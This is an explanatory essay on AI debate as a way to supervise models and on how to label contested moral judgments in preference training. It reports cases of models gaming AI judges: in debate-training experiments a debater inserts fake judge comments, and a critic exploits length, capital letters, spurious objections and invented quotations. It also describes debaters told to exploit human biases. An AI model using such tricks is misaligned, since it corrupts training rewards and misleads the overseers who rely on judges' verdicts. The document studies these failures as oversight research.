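These comparisons depend on how the consultant gets its answer. In the original version, from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is then right only half the time, however much the consultant knows. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when both the consultant and the judge were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer. If it is right 74% of the time, so is a judge who always believes it. Open consultancy is therefore harder for debate to beat, and it is closer to how the careers assistant advises its users.

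### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline. A strong model, the proposer, answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. In the debates, a second copy of the model acted as critic and decided whether it agreed with the answer. Both copies then argued their case to a weaker model, which judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden text.

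Accuracy is a misleading measure here. On one set of puzzles, the proposer was right about 61% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would be 61% accurate. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and averages the two. The score for each kind of answer is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

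The judge that approved everything would score 0.76 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 would be 0.38.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Consultancy | Full debate | One critique, no rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
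| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

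Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate did not help. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Since both conditions failed together, five pairs are too few to show which matters more. In every pair, the strong model was better at checking answers than at finding them. RLHF relies on that advantage, but it was not enough to make debate help in those two pairs.

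Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals 94–99% of the time. A developer who only wants a label could therefore ask for one critique instead of a full debate.

An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for approving and rejecting more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong answers, which doesn't have this fault. Balanced accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points in the same five combinations.

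The same researcher said that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates were not adversarial, and they suspect that the judges often just followed the critic. On one measure, the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, although some of that gap may arise because critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions. If the judge mostly repeats the critic, the label can't be much more accurate than the critic.

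### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, which puts more pressure on the judge than a single verdict does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not make the judges more accurate.

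Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also improves a model's own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. One debater, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticises her solution. A weaker judge, which the researchers never retrain, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. The baseline is the same training without Bob.

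The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on those answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

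Debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap between the judge and the answer key, but that gain is only two points, and the answer-key result comes from a single training run. The stability after the peak is more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and could take the rising reward as a reason to keep training.

Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob, and was doing so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, much as RLHF does with human raters. The model learned to exploit that judge even faster than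 the baseline judge.

But Bob could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words. Even so, he learned to quibble over the wording of problems and to use bold type and capital letters. In most runs his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because attacking them earned more reward.

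Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob lies, because the developer discards him after training and keeps only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible. They worry more that a word limit could keep him from explaining a subtle flaw. The same limit would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an employment contract, where just stating what three clauses say might take 150 words.

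Another experiment bears on Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with rewards based on an answer key it never saw. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

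They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then won with invented quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped the judge focus on the mathematics again, and her accuracy nearly matched its level in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, which fits Elasky and colleagues' results. Extra rounds may help mainly when the judge is too weak to check the work alone.

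Wells and three co-authors ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and that the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), probably to leave room for improvement. The limits on Bob's critiques may also matter, since Kenton and colleagues had similar trouble without them. Wells and co-authors' result also shows that a model's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse.

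Training can fail to produce honest agents even when honesty is provably the best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games, a type of debate designed to prevent obfuscated arguments (see the previous section). The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing useful.

### People who already have an opinion

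Human judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, both before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant assigned an answer to defend. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

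The consultant was persuasive even when it was wrong. It changed the minds of 75% of the people who wrongly disagreed with it and 51% of those who rightly disagreed. Consultancy also made people overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debate the score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

Debate seemed to help people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, but this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

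In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people's judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading one debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

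The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. Guessing would give 50%, so a final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest for a method meant to supply labels.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people answer related questions. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, not a significant improvement (p = 1.0). They suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group finished about as accurate as the one that answered the debated question. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit could transfer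 fully or not at all.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. With a majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after the debate, and with votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

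Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The two studies used different claims and models, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge that does well on one subject will do well on another.

### Rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side designs its arguments to exploit people's biases, which nobody had done in the experiments above. Two AI debaters argued about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side tried to exploit the judge's biases by stressing its first impression of the case, using fallacies or jargon, or writing more. That side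 was sometimes right about the culprit and sometimes wrong.

On average, a trick shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate the effect of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and had backfired with none of them. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the study does not show how often training would produce such tricks, though Bob's capital letters suggest that it can.

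People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of the tricks but harder to interpret, because there were only four stories and the speaking order within each story never changed. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the correct side spoke first.

Recognising a trick may help people resist it. People who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Neither comparison used random assignment, so more careful reading may explain both differences. A developer could test this by asking a random half of the judges to list the evidence for each side before they decide.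 Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that bias also affects methods simpler than debate.

### Why the results differ

How much a debate helps depends largely on what the judge lacks. If the judge hasn't read the evidence, such as an 80-page contract, a debater can quote it, which helps even a judge with little skill. If the judge can see everything but can't work out what it means, a quotation is not enough, and the judge has to be able to follow the critic's explanation. Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges could see the whole program but gained nothing from the critic.

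Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared debate with consultants who had to defend an assigned answer, so a judge who trusted them would be wrong about half the time. Part of debate's advantage in those studies may come from this handicap. Elasky et al. removed it and still found gains, but only with some models.

Debate can look useless in one test and valuable in another, perhaps because the tests measure it at different stages of training. Elasky and colleagues measured single verdicts on models that had not trained against the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit appeared once the model without an opponent had learned to fool the judge. An experiment without training would not show that benefit or the critic's tricks, which got worse with training.

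The debates in most of these studies were also much looser than the protocols with mathematical guarantees. The debaters wrote a few short speeches and did not have to keep splitting a claim until the judge could check one part. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser format. Kenton and colleagues' judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer was right. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do if it only had to check one small step.

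### An answer key in every experiment

All of these tasks, from the programming problems to the detective stories, had known answers, and the researchers needed those answers to discover most of the failures. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the reward rose throughout while the solutions got worse, which the researchers could detect only by using the answer key. Bob's success without a word limit would have been easier to notice because he won almost every debate, but a developer without an answer key couldn't have told whether Bob was exploiting the judge or Alice's solutions were really that bad.

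Elasky and colleagues recommend using debate only after checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. That check also needs labels, so the developer of the careers assistant could do it for short contracts but not for long ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that debate may work differently on harder questions and on political or ethical ones.

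For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge's verdicts in place of the ground truth. Researchers could then measure whether debate brings a weaker judge's verdicts closer to the stronger judge's. The stronger judge's verdicts would still be proxy labels, and the two judges might share some errors.

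## Contested moral judgments

A stronger judge does little to help the user who has been offered a better job far from a parent who needs care. Suppose the careers assistant advises taking the job, and 60 of 100 raters approve of the advice while 40 object. The label the developer should record depends on why the raters disagree.

Some of the 40 may have made a mistake. They share the standard of most of the 60, that the parent must be safe, but they missed the line about a sibling who lives next door. Others may have read everything and still believe that a grown child should be there in person, so they will object again next month, and to similar advice for other users. There may also be no fact about what the user owes the parent, in which case neither side is right.

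The developer can test for mistakes by telling the raters about the sibling and asking again. If 25 of the 40 who objected now approve, they probably shared the other raters' standard, and the 15 who still object probably hold different values. But no survey can show whether those 15 are wrong about a moral fact or no such fact exists, because they would give the same answers in both cases.

Standard preference training skips these questions. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this training treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one shared truth. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace most disagreement between annotators to systematic causes, such as ambiguous wording, rather than carelessness.

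### What a moral label would record

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral claim true. Each of the main views implies a different ground truth for the assistant's advice.

| View | What makes a moral claim true | What a correct label would record |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion | Whether the user really owes it to the parent to stay |
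| Constructivism | The outcome of a suitable procedure, such as agreement under fair conditions | What people who followed the procedure would conclude |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular person or society | Whether the standards of a named group require the user to stay |
| Error theory | Nothing, because moral claims try to state facts that do not exist | At most, people's attitudes or customs |

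A realist holds that even a unanimous panel of raters could be wrong. For a constructivist, a rater's quick verdict is only evidence of what that person would conclude under better conditions. A survey is easiest to justify under relativism, but the developer still has to specify whose standards count, and a user and their parent may come from different traditions. An error theorist could want the assistant to follow some moral code for practical reasons but wouldn't call the labels correct.

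The best-known argument against moral realism starts from moral disagreement. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people's moral views seem to reflect how they live. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts and others misperceive them, we have less reason to believe that moral facts exist.

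Moral realists reply that people also disagree about history and physics, where nearly everyone accepts that there are facts. Much moral disagreement could come from self-interest, poor reasoning or false beliefs about the circumstances. Mackie anticipated the comparison with science and answered that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, which doesn't seem to explain most moral disputes. The argument depends on whether people would still disagree if they were fully informed, impartial and careful. Nobody has seen people in that condition, so the evidence that would settle the argument is missing too.

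### How preference training counts votes

Developers rarely settle moral disagreements before training. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model, and the fitting procedure resolves the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule based on points. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favorite, one to their second choice and none to their last.

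Suppose the assistant could give three replies. Reply A tells the user to take the job and pay for care, B suggests asking the employer about remote work first, and C advises turning the job down. Sixty raters rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A.

| Reply | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B: ask about remote work | 60 | 80 | 140 |
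| C: turn it down | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins with 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a reward model does the same. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn replies, and a model that can give each reply any score. At the best fit, each reply's actual win rate against a random opponent $z$ equals the rate its score $r(y)$ predicts:

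$$\text{win rate of } y=\text{average over } z\text{ of }\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a reply with a higher win rate must have a higher score. In the example, the win rates are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. Under these scores, 58% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 40% do. More comparisons wouldn't correct this error, because giving each reply a single score can't match all three results.

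B may well be the best advice here, since nobody ranked it last. Borda count tends to favor such compromises over replies that some people love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box". Developers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule, which is a problem even for people who like the result.

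They can also change the rule by accident. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's verdict and discard the minority votes as noise. The reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests by 60 to 40, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the advice from B to A.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 raters falsely rank B last, A wins with 120 points, ahead of C with 100 and B with 80.

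### Arrow's theorem

The result also depends on which replies the developer compares, and on how many paraphrases of each. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. If the sample contains four equally good wordings of A, each wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins only 52%, so A ranks above B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer.

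In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some such defect is unavoidable. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, whatever those rankings are. It can't meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two;
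- no one person's ranking always prevails.

Borda count fails the second condition, as the effect of removing C shows. Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. Cycles should be rarer among raters who share many views.

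*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) considers choosing a reply at random, with odds set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. In the cycle above, each reply would get a one-third chance. That is fair to the raters, but two users with the same dilemma could get opposite moral advice.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask how strongly people feel, since his conditions apply to rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the well-being of 80% of users by 1 unit each and raises that of the other 20% by 100 units each. The average effect is a gain of 19.2 units, yet 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. If the benefit were only 2 units, the average effect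 would be a loss of 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't determine which option has the higher average value. Asking for ratings would help only if one person's 100 units meant the same as another's, and the developer would still have to judge whether adding up well-being is the right way to treat people.

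### Keeping the split

A developer could avoid taking a side by recording that 60% of raters approve. This at least records accurately what they think, and it makes tests easier to interpret. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if 60% of experts choose the majority label, another expert will probably match it only about 60% of the time. That expert's chance of matching at least 80 labels out of 100 is about 1.6 in 100,000. In a set of chest X-rays, three radiologists matched the majority of five colleagues about 95% of the time where the five agreed almost completely, but 63% where they were split three to two, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A moral test full of 60–40 questions would likewise barely distinguish a thoughtful assistant from one that guesses.

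Models are not yet good at reproducing such splits. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using 51,776 replies that judged them. On average, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from people's by 25 percentage points. The models did well where people agreed, but the gap was about 34 points on the most evenly split dilemmas, because the models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable". They also cited a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the models could imitate this forum, whose visitors are not a representative sample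 of the public.

Training on verifiable rewards may make models worse at predicting how people disagree. Ni and colleagues compared models trained that way with RLHF models built on the same base, using tasks such as spotting hate speech and choosing the more helpful chatbot reply. On the items that divided people most, the models trained on verifiable rewards predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Training on questions with one right answer might lead a model to treat every question as if it had one.

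Information about disagreement can be a useful warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. The training data mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, without recording which kind each rating was. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of each reply's range cut this to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

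Even a perfectly predicted split among raters only describes what people think, and people can be wrong. If 60% of raters in some society approved of forced marriage, a moral realist would not accept their approval as a label for good advice. Two people can also give the same verdict for incompatible reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore records the principles people and models choose to justify their verdicts, and uses the majority's verdict only as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". An assistant can tell the user that people disagree, but an AI agent that has to act must choose one course of action.

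### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the developer to say whose views should count when raters disagree. The system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new case. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of whom have cared for an elderly parent. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, predicts their verdicts and combines them into one result.

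The makeup of the jury can decide the verdict. Suppose 30% of raters who have been carers approve of telling the user to take the job, compared with 70% of other raters. On average, 60% of a twelve-person jury with three carers would approve, compared with 43% of one with eight. Someone might argue for more carers because they know what the work involves, or for fewer because they may resent people who leave. The developer has replaced a moral question about the job with one about who is entitled to judge it. This is more transparent than relying on an accidental majority, and people may find it easier to agree on a fair jury than on a verdict. But the jurors' votes are predicted, and the predictions may be poor for groups with few raters in the data.

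### Public input into written principles

Developers can also ask the public for general principles instead of verdicts. In a method called Constitutional AI, they train a model to follow a written list of principles, its constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After removing duplicates and irrelevant statements, they had 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

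They sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. It has 80% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This scoring method partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

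Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias than the one with Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics. These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but the study had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

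The strongest objection is that selecting for agreement removes the contested questions. "Respect people's choices" and "protect the vulnerable" might both easily win agreement, but the user with the job offer needs to know which matters more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model.

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared public opinion with the company's existing rules for its models, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive requests, and a model ranked the same replies by the Model Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. They differed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the resulting proposals after internal review and rejecting others. It left disagreement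 among the participants for future research.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. This would prevent a narrow majority from being mistaken for a consensus. The assistant would still need a rule for what to do when a contested provision applies.

### Expert panels

If untrained raters judge badly, developers can turn to experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Forum AI, tested on AI answers about news and politics. Senior experts explain how they assess an answer, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label examples, and developers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels.

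One standard was political neutrality. Two experts independently labeled about 160 answers as neutral or not, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judge's F1 score against the final labels was 0.86. The experts' agreement on whether an answer leaned left or right was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

People who follow the same written standards can agree whether or not the standards are good. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might produce different labels. When experts disagree deeply, the company consults a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. Elangovan and colleagues would count a senior adjudicator's label as one more opinion. Goldfarb and colleagues also recognise that a single label hides ambiguity that may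 matter, and they plan to record this ambiguity in future.

The case for experts rests partly on work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular and experts get enough feedback to learn. Doctors can find out whether a patient recovered, but a philosopher who advises someone to leave a sick parent never gets a result that shows the advice was morally wrong, though they may learn that the parent was miserable. Experts can still help with moral questions by spotting bad arguments and overlooked facts, which other experts can check.

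### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses experts in this way. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas but no correct verdicts. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, such as identifying who is affected or explaining how to balance two duties. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets.

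To check whether the criteria favored one side, experts wrote strong essays for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), although 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest bias. The models tested are now more than a year old. They met 72–86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 27–65% of those for logically weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their scores in mathematics or coding.

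Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark underrates models. A good answer needn't mention every relevant point, so they asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered 68–72%. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

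But a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, and one with 8 billion covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either identifying moral considerations is easy for language models, or the AI judge gives too much credit for long lists of general points. Neither study shows that models give the considerations the right weight, and the raters of the careers advice disagree about those weights. The criteria are also moral judgments. Over 70% of the philosophers were from the United States or Britain, and a panel from societies with stronger duties to parents might have given a weight of +3 to different criteria.

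### Weighing moral theories

Another approach is for the assistant to assign each moral theory a probability, score each action under each theory, and pick the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if it gives a 60% chance to a theory that counts only well-being and 40% to one that stresses duties to family, it multiplies an action's score under the first theory by 0.6 and its score under the second by 0.4, then adds the results.

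| Action | Well-being theory (60%) | Family-duty theory (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying ranks higher, even though the more probable theory favors leaving. This seems reasonable, much as it can be reasonable to insure a house that probably won't burn down. Someone who followed only the most probable theory would ignore how serious a mistake could be.

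The difficulty is in choosing the −20, because neither theory provides a way to convert its units into the other's. If the assistant had scored the breach of duty at −10, taking the job would have come out ahead by 2 points. A theory that assigns enormous stakes to everything could also dominate the average, even if its probability were tiny.

Some theories only rank actions, without measuring how much better one is than another. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed treating such theories as voters, weighted by their probability, and applying the Borda count. If a theory with a 60% chance ranks the three replies A, B, C and one with a 40% chance ranks them B, C, A, reply B wins again, and again only because C is included.

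The probabilities assigned to moral theories have no label either, since no experiment reveals which theory is true. A survey of philosophers would only show another split in opinion. Models may also represent some theories better than others. *MoReBench* tested how well models reason within a particular theory. The models met about 65% of the criteria for utilitarianism and for Kant's ethics, but 57% for a theory that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people.

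### What people would conclude after ideal reflection

A developer could aim for the conclusions people would reach after careful thought instead of their present opinions. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of such thinking reflective equilibrium. People compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit. The user might start with the principle that family should never limit a career, notice that it would justify abandoning a dying parent, and weaken it.

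In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes converged. This would avoid locking in today's moral mistakes, which is an advantage over any survey.

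If the label is what humanity would judge after ideal reflection, nobody can check a system's prediction of it, because nobody has observed humanity in that state. Researchers can observe small steps towards it, such as how raters' verdicts change after a week's thought or after a debate has settled the facts. But these changes may not be improvements, because misleading arguments can also change minds.

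Reflection might also lead people to different moral views depending on where they started or which arguments they heard first. A person with consistently cruel principles could already be in reflective equilibrium. Yudkowsky's proposal rules this out only if people become kinder as they become better informed and more like their ideal selves, or if someone builds kindness into the ideal. Building it in would decide part of the moral question in advance. Constructivists may accept this, since they think some procedure of this kind makes moral claims true, but they disagree about which one.

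### Waiting for better judgment

A developer who can't defend any of these labels could put off choosing one by training the assistant to explain the considerations and leave the decision to the user, keeping the assistant's principles easy to revise, and avoiding irreversible steps. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should similarly reflect for a long time before making irreversible choices about its future.

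Whether a developer should wait before choosing depends on how much its judgment would improve. Suppose it has two possible policies and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The right one has a value of 10 and the wrong one has none, so choosing now has an expected value of 5. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces the value by 2. If the developer would know the answer by then, waiting has an expected value of 8. If it would be only 60% likely to choose correctly, waiting has an expected value of 4, and it should choose now.

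The developer cannot tell when moral judgment has improved enough, so they have to estimate the benefit of waiting and can never check the estimate. The downsides are uncertain too, especially if the distant effects of waiting are as hard to weigh as those in Greaves's complex cases. Later judges could also be worse. If people take moral advice from AI models in the meantime, their views may come to resemble the models' views, and their agreement with the models would then be weak evidence that the models were right.

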